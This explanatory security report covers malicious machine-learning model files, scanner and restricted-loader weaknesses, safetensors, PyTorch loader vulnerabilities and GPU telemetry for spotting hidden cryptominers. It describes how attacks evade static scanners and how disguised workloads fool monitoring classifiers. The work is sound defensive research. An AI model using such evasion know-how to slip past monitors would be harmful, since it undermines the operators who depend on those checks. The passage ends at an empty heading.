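A scanner that finds a Lambda layer in a Keras file can decode the stored function and list its bytecode instructions, much as it lists the opcodes in a pickle. This often reveals an attack. For example, a layer that is supposed to scale the brightness of an image is suspicious if its code imports a module for starting other programs.

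Bytecode is much more flexible than a pickle's own instructions. It can contain loops and conditions, build a function's name while it runs, or download more code. A scanner that only reads bytecode may not be able to determine what the code will do.

No scanner can correctly classify every function as harmful or harmless. A function could, for example, run a calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation finishes. To classify every such function correctly, a scanner would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A scanner therefore has to miss some harmful functions, flag some harmless ones or leave some unclassified.

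A scanner that flags every Lambda layer doesn't have to work out what each one does, but it also flags the many that only do arithmetic and misses Keras attacks that don't use one. After researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a Keras loading flaw that can be exploited without a Lambda layer, Protect AI added a rule for it, but weeks later other scanners on Hugging Face still missed files that exploited it.

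Some scanners don't examine Keras files at all. The 2024 study that introduced ModelTracer found 581 files in Keras's older H5 format that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged, because it looked only for pickles. Nobody had shown that these files were malicious, but the lack of a warning wasn't evidence that they were safe.

### Why scan at all?

Scanning still has advantages despite these failures. The list-based scanners take about a quarter of a second or less per file, and a static scan finishes before any of the model's code has run. A hub can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it. The RE-MOAT paper suggests keeping static scanners to reject known attacks quickly and using dynamic ones to look for new attacks.

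Scanners also do well against the attacks found on model hubs so far. Pradhan and colleagues ran five tools on 85 malicious models from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, though both missed all 3,000 of the researchers' new attack files. Fickling caught all 85, which is less impressive because it flags nearly everything, and ModelTracer caught 63. Most of the 85 called Python's `exec` function directly, which nearly every denylist includes.

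Publishing an attack makes it less useful to attackers. After researchers showed how to hide malicious code behind a second pickle in the same file, PickleScan's developers updated the scanner, and it now catches all five published examples. But ModelScan still missed all five in Pradhan and colleagues' test.

The 84-out-of-85 result probably overstates how well scanners do against real attackers. Those models came from an earlier project that searched about 760,000 models with an automated detector, so the collection leaves out any attack that the detector missed.

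## Safer formats and restricted loaders: tests and adoption

A scanner has to recognise an attack to stop it. Safer file formats and restricted loaders can stop attacks that nobody has seen before, because they give a file few or no ways to call a function. However, the safest formats store less of the model, and restricted loaders refuse many harmless files.

### What a safetensors file contains

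A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the start and end positions of its data. The header can also hold a short table of text notes, called metadata. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

To load the file, the safetensors library reads the header, checks it and turns each block of bytes into a tensor. If a tensor's data runs from position *s* to position *e*, its dimensions are *d₁* to *dₖ*, and each number takes *b* bytes, the library checks that

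*e* − *s* = *b* × *d₁* × *d₂* × … × *dₖ*.

A 1,024 × 1,024 table of four-byte numbers, for example, must take up exactly 4,194,304 bytes.

The safetensors library never imports or calls anything named in the file. The text "datetime" in a pickle can make Python import a module, but in a safetensors header it could only be a label. An attacker would need a bug in the library to run code through the format itself. Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit.

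### What the audit checked

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI hired Trail of Bits to look for security bugs in the Safetensors library. In March 2023, two consultants spent a week reading the code, running automated analysis tools and testing whether saved arrays loaded unchanged. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems, none of them high severity.

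The most notable problem was that the library accepted extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs could then load different models from the same file. The consultants demonstrated the technique with their own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive. The library now rejects files with extra data.

Another problem was that a tool for converting PyTorch models to safetensors loaded the original pickle without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. The consultants didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the tool on its own servers, and left the severity undetermined.

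Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems, three of them with documentation or warnings. The conversion tool, for example, now warns the user and asks for confirmation. The tenth, which concerned empty tensors, remained because fixing it would have broken compatibility with PyTorch.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. This is good evidence for such a simple format, but it comes from one short review of a 2023 version. Kellas and colleagues mention "audits", but the two documents they cite, a report and its announcement, both concern this one audit.

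### What safetensors leaves open

A safetensors file doesn't define the model, so the code and settings that do must come from elsewhere. In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks described three libraries in which malicious settings could run code: NVIDIA's NeMo; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which makes forecasts from data collected over time; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files.

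All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra reads a name from the settings, imports whatever has that name and calls it with arguments that are also in the settings. The libraries' developers meant to use it only to create objects from their own classes, but Hydra accepts any callable, including Python functions that run text as code. FlexTok could read its settings from the metadata of a safetensors file. The format treated this metadata as plain text, but FlexTok passed it to Hydra, which could then call a function named in it.

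The developers of all three libraries have fixed the flaws, and as of December 2025 Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that exploited them. The company also counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use. Almost 50 of these use Hydra in some way, but the company doesn't report how many of those are vulnerable.

Model definitions can also come from PyTorch Hub, which runs code from GitHub repositories. Before version 2.11, PyTorch by default printed a warning and then ran code from repositories outside its trusted list. It now prompts users to confirm before running that code.

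### How GGUF, ONNX and Skops differ

| Format | What it stores | How code might still run |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Weights and text notes | A separate model definition, or a library that treats the notes as instructions |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and often a template for formatting conversations | A flaw in the program that reads the file or processes the template |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | An operation that does more than arithmetic, or an outside library that adds operations |
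| Skops | A description of a scikit-learn model's Python objects | An object that the user wrongly approves, or a flaw in the checks |

GGUF, released in August 2023, is designed for running language models quickly. Programs that open GGUF files normally have their own code for each model design they support, so the file only has to name the design. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in GGUF.

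Converting a model to ONNX discards the original Python object and keeps only its calculations. The converted model works well for making predictions but is less suitable for further training. Kellas and colleagues note that some ONNX operations could be misused in particular settings, though they knew of no real attacks.

Skops is the closest of the three to pickle in what it can restore, so its safety depends more on the library's checks and the user's judgement. Digregorio and colleagues note that the Skops developers warn of possible unresolved security issues.

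### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's weights-only loader still reads pickles, but it uses its own, stricter unpickler. Its allowlist covers the callables needed to rebuild tensors and simple Python values. If a file needs anything else, the loader stops with an error. Users can add names to the list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe.

PyTorch introduced the loader as an option in version 1.13, in late 2022. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a November 2024 notice to developers, announced that the loader had become the default in test builds and would be the default from version 2.6. The notice cited a recent attack by a ByteDance intern as an example of the danger of unrestricted pickles. PyTorch released version 2.6 in January 2025 and described the new default as an important security improvement.

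PyTorch's default restriction on loading doesn't protect users if another library turns it off. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models need callables outside the allowlist. Someone who loads a model through flair therefore gets an unrestricted pickle loader, even with a recent version of PyTorch.

Other libraries relied on the default without checking which version of PyTorch was installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) records that part of Transformers loaded saved training files without enabling restricted loading, which left users of PyTorch versions before 2.6 exposed.

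### Flaws in the weights-only loader

Researchers have found serious flaws in the loader itself. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry on the site of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a malicious model could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the weights-only setting on. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. PyTorch could pass files in TorchScript, an older format for whole models, to a separate loading routine that the restriction didn't cover.

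PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and was the first version to use the weights-only loader by default, so the flaw affected people who had turned the protection on in an older version. Its developers released the fix about three months before the CVE came out in April 2025.

A malicious file could exploit a second flaw to corrupt memory and possibly run code in versions before 2.10.0, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry for *CVE-2026-24747*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives two causes. The loader let a file use SETITEM, the opcode for adding an entry to a dictionary, on objects that weren't dictionaries. It also didn't check that the stated size of a block of numbers matched its real size.

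*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in size. Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported it to PyTorch's security team in December 2025, and the team closed the report a month later as out of scope. The article doesn't name the version tested or mention CVE-2026-24747, so it's unclear whether version 2.10.0 fixes the problem. Cherny says the flaw leads to remote code execution, but the article explains only how a file can read and write memory outside its own data. Turning that into reliable code execution is usually much harder than naming a function in an ordinary pickle.

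One of these flaws bypassed the allowlist entirely, and the others exploited errors in how PyTorch handled permitted data. None came from a dangerous function on the list. The loader is still much safer than unrestricted pickle, but only in an up-to-date version. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two Debian releases with vulnerable copies of PyTorch, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0. PyTorch added an explanation of the loader's limitations to its documentation in October 2025.

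### How many harmless models the default loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories in their survey that offered only pickled models. They listed the callables in each model and compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable outside the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, including automated ones.

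Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Adding them to the allowlist would make the loader much more convenient, but someone would first have to establish that an attacker couldn't misuse them. This is difficult because some functions that attackers can misuse also have legitimate uses, such as Python's `getattr` in YOLO models.

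Users could instead check each model themselves, but few would do this for every model they download. Kellas and colleagues checked a flair model with more than a million downloads, which Hugging Face's scanner had marked as needing attention. They reviewed the model's operations and the flair library's source code before concluding that the model was harmless.

### How PickleBall derives a policy

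PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' own restricted loader, generates a separate allowlist for each kind of model. It assumes that the user trusts the library that loads the model, but not the model file. By analyzing the library's source code without running it, PickleBall works out which callables a legitimate file would need:

1. It starts with the class of model that the user expects to load.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the file to import and call whatever callable the method returns. It then examines the types of the callable's arguments.
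3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import the class, but not to call it as a function. It then examines the class's subclasses and the types of data that its objects hold.
4. It repeats the process for every new class it finds, until there are none left.

Suppose a model class holds one tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk. The policy lets the file import the model class and the reading function, but call only the reading function. If a file tries to run a system command, it fails because the library's definition of the model doesn't require a function that runs system commands.

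PickleBall enforces the policy with a modified version of Python's pickle machine. It checks every import and call and prevents a file from renaming one callable to look like another.

The analysis can miss legitimate callables because Python programs can add new kinds of data to an object while running. PickleBall therefore keeps loading a file that imports something outside the policy. It substitutes a harmless placeholder for the import and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many models contain leftover training details that aren't used for predictions, so they work normally when placeholders replace those details.

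### PickleBall's test

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model passed if it loaded without an error and gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle. The researchers tested every malicious model against each library's policy.

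| Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (static scanner) | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer (dynamic scanner) | 0 (0%) | 40 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loader | 95 (37.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| PickleBall | 51 (20.2%) | 0 (0%) |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 for the weights-only loader. The weights-only loader accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four (flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO). PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four. Two speech models loaded a second pickle while making predictions, so PickleBall rejected them, although the weights-only loader accepted them.

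YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. Many of these files referred to the same library by different names, so a permitted callable could appear under a name that wasn't on the list. Without the YOLO models, PickleBall's success rate would have been 96%, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many of them the sample included.

The test sample also understates how practical the weights-only loader is for most people. The loader refused 38% of the harmless models in the sample but affected only 15% of the repositories in the survey. The researchers had chosen libraries with their own model classes because PickleBall is designed for those.

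PickleBall increased unpickling time by an average of 2.62%. The researchers measured this against the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the C version that Python normally uses, so the slowdown for an ordinary user could be larger. Generating a policy took 9 to 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, before PickleBall could analyze it properly.

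### The attacks that remain

The 84 malicious models all called functions that legitimate models don't need, such as those that run system commands. Any allowlist that leaves out those functions will block such models, so stopping all 84 is limited evidence of security. The test didn't include attacks designed to use only permitted functions.

Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted callables, or give them unusual arguments, to do something their developers never intended. PickleBall's policies leave some room for this because they let a file call 61 to 64 different callables, while the harmless models from any one library used between 2 and 11. The researchers knew of no such attack against PickleBall or the weights-only loader, and left the question for future work.

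PickleBall also doesn't protect against altered weights or malicious code outside the pickle, such as a Python script in the same repository.

### How common pickled models are

Two surveys give very different figures for how many popular Hugging Face repositories contain pickles.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661 of any age, in March 2025 | 10,023 created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
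| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How they identified pickles | File extensions | File extensions, then Hugging Face's scan results or their own checks |
| Repositories with pickles | 44.9% | 9.3% |

Only the first survey includes old repositories, whose owners often keep a pickled copy for people with older software, so these figures don't show that the use of pickle fell by four-fifths in a year. Both could be correct at the same time. For example, with invented numbers, if 30% of popular repositories were new, and 9.3% of the new ones and 60% of the older ones had pickles, the overall share would be about 45%.

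The surveys' methods also differ, although this probably matters less. Qin and colleagues checked for false matches and ruled out only 580 of their 10,125 suspected pickles (about 6%), far too few to explain the gap between the surveys. The low figure for new repositories suggests that publishers of recent popular models mostly choose other formats.

Kellas and colleagues also took measurements at ten points over about two years and found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickles were rising. But the number of popular repositories in their data grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over the same period, so the rise in downloads doesn't mean pickle's share was growing.

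Many of these downloads may not have involved loading a pickle. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, compared with just over 400 million for those with only pickles. According to EleutherAI, Transformers loads the safetensors copy if the safetensors library is installed.

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reported in April that Hugging Face had contributed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation. Safetensors' maintainers described the move as a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default.

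### What signing a model proves

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of its files and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature doesn't show that the files are harmless, since a signed pickle can still contain malicious code.

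A signature is useful only if the user knows whose key to expect. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have put a valid signature on the fake repository with their own key. Users would have noticed the fraud only by checking the signature against OpenAI's key. Cherny warns that attackers may also take over a real researcher's account. If they got the researcher's signing key too, a malicious file they signed would pass even this check.

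The signature needs to cover the configuration files and Python code as well as the weights. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed weights alone and change the code that loads them. Converting a model to another format changes its bytes, so whoever converts it has to sign the new file, and users have to trust that person too.

### Isolation and limits on outgoing connections

If malicious code runs anyway, isolation limits what it can reach. A user can load the model in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the system, or in a virtual machine, which also has its own operating system. Neither should contain passwords, cloud keys or private files that the model doesn't need. A virtual machine usually protects better, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and a flaw there can let code out of the container.

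Isolation is already common. Qin and colleagues loaded suspected pickles in a container, and Digregorio and colleagues found that the model hub Kaggle relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks. These examples show that isolation is practical, but they don't measure how often an attacker could escape. Cherny recommends both signing and isolation but tested neither.

Isolation alone does little to prevent mining, because a miner can use any GPU that the container makes available to the model. Blocking outgoing connections is more effective, because the miner that Szabo and Hadad demonstrated needs the network to reach the machine and to earn money.

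The simplest approach is to download all the model's files, then disconnect the isolated environment from the network before loading them. This would also have blocked attacks using the kernel flaw in Transformers, because the library downloaded the attacker's code while loading the model (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-4372*, 2026). If the environment needs some outside access, a public model hub is a poor choice for its list of permitted addresses, because attackers can upload files there too.

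A user with an untrusted pickle can also convert it to safetensors in an isolated environment and copy only the new file out. Malicious code might run during the conversion and alter the weights, but the new file won't contain the pickle's instructions.

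## Experiments on telling mining from machine learning on a GPU

Szabo and Hadad argued that a cryptominer can hide on a GPU because people expect AI models to keep it busy. Experiments partly support this, since GPU utilisation, which operators commonly watch, can be close to 100% for both a miner and a neural network. But other readings from the same GPU differ enough for software to tell mining from training in most tests, at least when the miner has the GPU to itself. A miner launched by a malicious model file would usually run alongside the model, a harder case that few researchers have tested.

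### What an operator can read from a GPU

NVIDIA GPUs constantly measure their own activity, and any monitoring program can read the results through NVIDIA's management library. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, all of which are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. Collecting these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the GPU. Nsight Compute, a tool for finding out why GPU code is slow, can make the code take 13 to 54 times as long, so it's impractical for permanent monitoring.

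| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time that the GPU is running anything | How much of the GPU is working |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time that the GPU is reading or writing its memory | How full the memory is |
| Memory used | Space that programs have reserved | Whether they are using it |
| Power | Electricity drawn, in watts | Which calculation draws it |
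| Temperature | Heat of the chip | The effect of the room and the cooling |
| Clock speeds (processor and memory) | How fast each is running | Whether the work is useful |
| Data transfer (in and out) | Traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer | Work that stays on the GPU |

The name "utilisation" suggests the share of the GPU in use, but it's really a share of time. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page of its programming manual, defines it as

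*U* = (time with at least one kernel running) / (length of the sample period),

where a kernel is a program running on the GPU and the sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second. The size of the kernel makes no difference. An A100, for example, has 108 streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of cores that can work independently. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that a job on just one of them can read as 100% utilised, although it occupies 1/108 of the processors, or about 0.9%.

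A kernel can occupy every multiprocessor and still use them poorly, for instance because it is waiting for data. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) notes that the standard utilisation figure doesn't show this, and that researchers have still built systems that use the figure to decide which jobs can share a GPU.

"Memory utilisation" causes similar confusion. A large model can fill the memory and still have a low reading when it's idle between users' questions. Basu compared language models with miners of the cryptocurrency Pearl, but the figure for the miners' memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can move per second) may be NVIDIA's standard memory reading, which measures time rather than the amount of data moved. If so, it isn't directly comparable with the bandwidth that Basu expects from a language model.

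Data-centre operators can get more detail from NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a separate monitoring tool that can report up to ten times a second with little effect on performance. Sheinberg and colleagues used it on a university cluster of 319 GPUs. On a machine with four GPUs, their monitoring program used about 0.9% of a single CPU core.

Their results suggest that machines used for AI and science are not always busy. Over ten days in autumn 2024, the cluster used 29% of its computing capacity. Half of the jobs that ran on one GPU kept less than 5% of its multiprocessors active on average. A thief could mine on most of the idle multiprocessors without raising the standard utilisation figure, because a small job that always has a kernel running already reads as 100%. Power use would rise, and so would the finer measure of multiprocessor activity.

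### Why mining and training can look different

Training repeats a cycle in which the computer copies a batch of examples to the GPU, runs them through the model, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Training occasionally pauses to test the model or save a copy. These stages use the GPU differently, so the readings tend to rise and fall, and data moves in and out of the GPU.

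A miner repeats one calculation with a different starting number each time, so its load on the GPU is steady. It transfers little data because it needs only a small description of the next block and rarely has a result to send back. Basu suggests that rental companies could recognise mining by this combination of steady load and low data transfer.

Training also needs a lot of memory. Adam, a common training method, keeps four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the latest suggested change, and two running averages. At four bytes each, training a model with a billion weights needs 16 GB, not counting intermediate results.

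None of these differences is reliable alone. A small model needs little memory, and a well-organised training program may hardly pause. Miners also differ from each other. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Ethash, a GPU mining algorithm, as two rounds of hashing with 64 random lookups in a large table between them. The lookups take most of the time, so memory speed limits the miner, but Pearl's miners seem to use memory lightly.

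The amount of memory miners reserve varies just as much. In the tests for *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, every miner filled at least 96% of the memory on a 12 GB card, while Basu's Pearl miners took less than 4 GB. A detector that looked only for full memory, or only for nearly empty memory, would therefore miss some miners.

A single snapshot isn't enough to recognise training either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of models that were not training and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of data moved. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. Their detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

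### Detectors before 2026

Research on covert mining began with CPUs. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues used hardware performance counters (HPC), which count events inside a processor, such as failed attempts to find data in its fast local memory. They recorded these counts on two laptops for miners of 11 cryptocurrencies and for 11 other demanding tasks. Their classifier distinguished mining from the other tasks with at least 99.9% accuracy, and five seconds of data was enough.

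It also recognised Bitcoin mining programs that weren't in its training data, because any program that mines Bitcoin has to compute the same function. However, a profile learned on one model of processor didn't work on another. Gangwal and colleagues expected the method to work on GPUs but left testing that to future work.

*Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) examines how to tell mining from machine learning on a GPU. According to a summary in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, CPU counters alone couldn't detect GPU miners reliably, but adding the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power and two utilisation figures raised the detection rate to 99.86%.

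Xiao and colleagues put a magnetic sensor costing about $3 against the outside of a computer and measured the field from the GPU's power cables, so they needed no software readings. On a GTX 1080 Ti, mining produced a distinct peak at about 1.5 kHz, which didn't appear during deep-learning training, 3D graphics, video decryption or a physics simulation. Across 14 GPU models, their detector caught more than 98% of mining on average, with a false-positive rate below 0.7%.

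An attacker who has taken over the whole computer can falsify its software readings but can't reach a separate sensor. However, every machine needs its own sensor. The method may also miss some newer miners that make little use of memory, because the peak vanished when Xiao and colleagues removed the memory lookups from Ethash.

In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024), Dmitry Tanana describes a much simpler detector. Tanana ran three XMRig configurations and three legitimate programs on a Windows PC, then wrote a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. The miners used about 92% of the GPU on average, but so did some of the legitimate programs. Variation in utilisation was more useful, with a standard deviation below 3.1 percentage points for the miners and at least 4.7 for the video game and the 3D design program. A GPU stress-testing program was as steady as the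 miners, and only its memory use distinguished it from them.

In the final test, the detector caught eight of ten new XMRig configurations (80%) and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs (20%). The two it missed deliberately varied their load. Because the test included so few programs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 44% to 97% for detection and 1% to 72% for false positives. None of the legitimate programs trained or ran an AI model, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on an AI server.

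The best evidence from a real cluster comes from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). They labelled 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks of 26 kinds, and tested whether a classifier could identify the kind from a minute of GPU readings. They calculated how strongly each pair of the seven readings varied together, including each reading paired with itself, and gave the resulting 28 numbers to a random forest, the kind of classifier that SafePickle used on opcodes.

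The classifier identified the right kind of network 93.0% of the time in the middle of a job, compared with about 4% for a random guess. In the first minute, it was right only 81.8% of the time, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. If GPU readings can distinguish one neural network from another, they should also distinguish a neural network from a miner, but Tang and colleagues couldn't test this because the labelled jobs included no mining.

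### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) wanted to know whether a regulator could detect secret AI training from GPU telemetry, not how to find cryptojackers. They included a wide range of AI work, as well as mining, which was one of the other activities that training might be confused with.

The researchers carried out 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, although their breakdown of the workloads by category adds up to 149. They used nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Of the runs, 867 trained a model, 352 used an already trained model (inference) and 185 did something else, such as scientific calculation or video processing. Only 36 runs mined cryptocurrency. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the training as other work.

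They took the nine readings about once a second and divided each run into 30-second windows. For each window they calculated 166 statistics, including averages, the amount of variation and whether a pattern repeated at regular intervals. They then used a random forest to predict whether the GPU was training a model, and always tested it on runs it hadn't been trained on.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training, and its false-positive rate was 3.06%. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, so a monitor could respond quickly.

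The two error rates swap roles when the goal is to find a miner. Suppose a company uses its GPUs only for training and wants an alarm whenever one does something else. The alarm would miss the 3.06% of other work that the classifier mistakes for training, and would go off falsely for the 1.1% of training that it fails to recognise. With 1,000 GPUs all training normally, that is about 11 false alarms in each round of checks. Requiring several suspicious windows in a row before raising the alarm would remove some of these, but not those caused by a training job that consistently looks unusual.

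The classifier helps much less on a server that runs finished models for users, because the correct label for both the miner and the legitimate model is "not training". Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-step version that first decides whether the work is machine learning at all. The server's operator needs that first step, but they don't report a separate score for it.

Rahman and Tajdari also don't give a separate score for mining. The 36 mining runs were about 7% of the runs that weren't training. If the mining runs were as long as the others, the classifier could have mistaken nearly half of them for training without exceeding its overall false-positive rate. It probably did much better, since Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy in a separate evaluation that left out disguised runs.

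### Moving a detector to another GPU

Gangwal and colleagues had difficulty with unfamiliar processors, and the same problem occurs with GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one model of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%, but a classifier trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance.

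Training on several GPU models largely solved the problem. After training on eight of the nine models, the classifier scored at least 99.4% on the ninth. A detector developed on one gaming PC is therefore a poor choice for a data centre, but a cloud company with many kinds of GPU could probably build one that also works on models it buys later.

### What happened when the workload was disguised

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised model training and then improved the classifier. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, first when it had learned only from undisguised workloads, and then when it had learned from other disguises but not the one being tested.

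| Round | Learned from undisguised work only | Learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader had studied the classifier | not reported | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Its average detection rate for unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the fifth round. High accuracy on ordinary work did not guarantee that the classifier would catch someone trying to hide mining, but training on some disguises helped it detect others.

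These rates don't carry over to disguised mining, because the hidden activity in every disguised run was training. Some runs made training resemble mining, the opposite of what a cryptojacker would want. Training is also physically harder to hide than mining. Working backwards through a model takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so training needs about three times as much as inference on the same data. Someone who wants a trained model has to use the energy for that computation somewhere, while a miner has no such minimum and can run as slowly as its owner likes. Gangwal and colleagues reasonably reply that a slower miner earns less, but a thief may accept lower earnings.

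The experiment also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. On one desktop PC, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by the GPU with readings from a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so an untampered reading is accurate. Falsifying the readings would normally require administrator rights, which code from a malicious model file often lacks.

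### A miner running beside a model

Rahman and Tajdari don't describe any run in which a miner shared a GPU with a real model. Sharing can weaken the signals a detector depends on. Xiao and colleagues found that the magnetic peak from mining was lost in the background noise when a graphics program ran at the same time, because the GPU kept switching between the two. They recovered the peak by removing noise and combining several recordings.

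In *GPU in the Blind Spot*, Puspa and Chowdhury (2025) studied the effect of cryptomining on computers that monitor road traffic, where a slow response could be dangerous. On an RTX 2060, a consumer GPU, they ran a YOLOv8 model that detected objects in several video streams while T-Rex, a cryptominer, ran in the background. The frame rate fell by 50%, and power use rose by up to 90%.

Both changes are easy to notice. But power draw can rise by 90% only if the model alone was drawing no more than about 53% of the power that it and the miner drew together. A GPU already close to its power limit cannot draw that much more, so the slowdown would be the better clue.

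Puspa and Chowdhury also trained classifiers on the GPU's readings and describe all of them as highly accurate. This is direct evidence that telemetry can reveal a miner running alongside a machine-learning model, but they tested only one kind of GPU, one miner and one application. Classifiers trained on one kind of GPU can do badly on others, so these results aren't enough to predict a detection rate elsewhere.

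*Hidden Risks of Unmonitored GPUs in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Puspa and Chowdhury, 2026), a follow-up study, tested a similar video system on an RTX 4060. The competing program was a generic heavy calculation that the researchers don't identify as a miner. The frame rate dropped from about 119 to 31 frames a second as soon as the program started, and recovered when it stopped. GPU utilisation rose from a moderate level to nearly 100%, and the temperature rose from about 34 °C and settled at 73–74 °C. Nothing crashed and no error appeared, so an operator who checked only that the system was running would have missed the problem.

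Slowdowns are easy to notice in a video system because it should process a known number of frames per second. Researchers often don't know how fast a new training job should run, so they may blame a slow one on their own code. Puspa and Chowdhury's competing programs also took a large share of the GPU. A miner that took 5% would lower the frame rate far less, and neither study measures whether anyone would detect it.

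### Mining that uses the same arithmetic as AI

Pearl's use of matrix multiplication removes one difference between mining and machine learning. To try for a reward, a miner chooses two matrices and computes a hash that commits it to them. It then adds noise derived from that hash, multiplies the altered matrices, and hashes the intermediate results to see whether they meet the network's target. Basu found that the network checks the arithmetic and the range of the numbers, but not whether the numbers came from an AI model. The network accepts random numbers, so a miner can use them without loading a model.

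For now, Pearl miners are fairly easy to distinguish from large language models because the miners use so little memory. Basu also expects a language model's computation to drop periodically while it fetches stored information about the conversation, and saw no such drops when mining on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X. However, Basu didn't test a classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari don't mention Pearl, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a classifier would distinguish Pearl miners from language models.

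A miner that reused the multiplications from the victim's own model would be much harder to recognise, and in theory it would hardly slow the model down. If an ordinary multiplication takes *N* steps, the method that Komargodski and Weinstein designed takes

*N* × (1 + *o*(1)),

where *o*(1) stands for an overhead that shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow.

Mining this way would be harder than starting a separate miner, because the attacker would have to change the software that runs the victim's model. Pearl's reference software already has an optional connection to vLLM, a popular program for running language models, so an attacker wouldn't have to write all the code. The theory also describes very large matrices, and Basu's estimate of how much real AI work would slow a miner suggests that the overhead isn't negligible in practice. Nobody has published GPU readings from such a miner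 on a victim's machine.

### How far GPU work hides a miner

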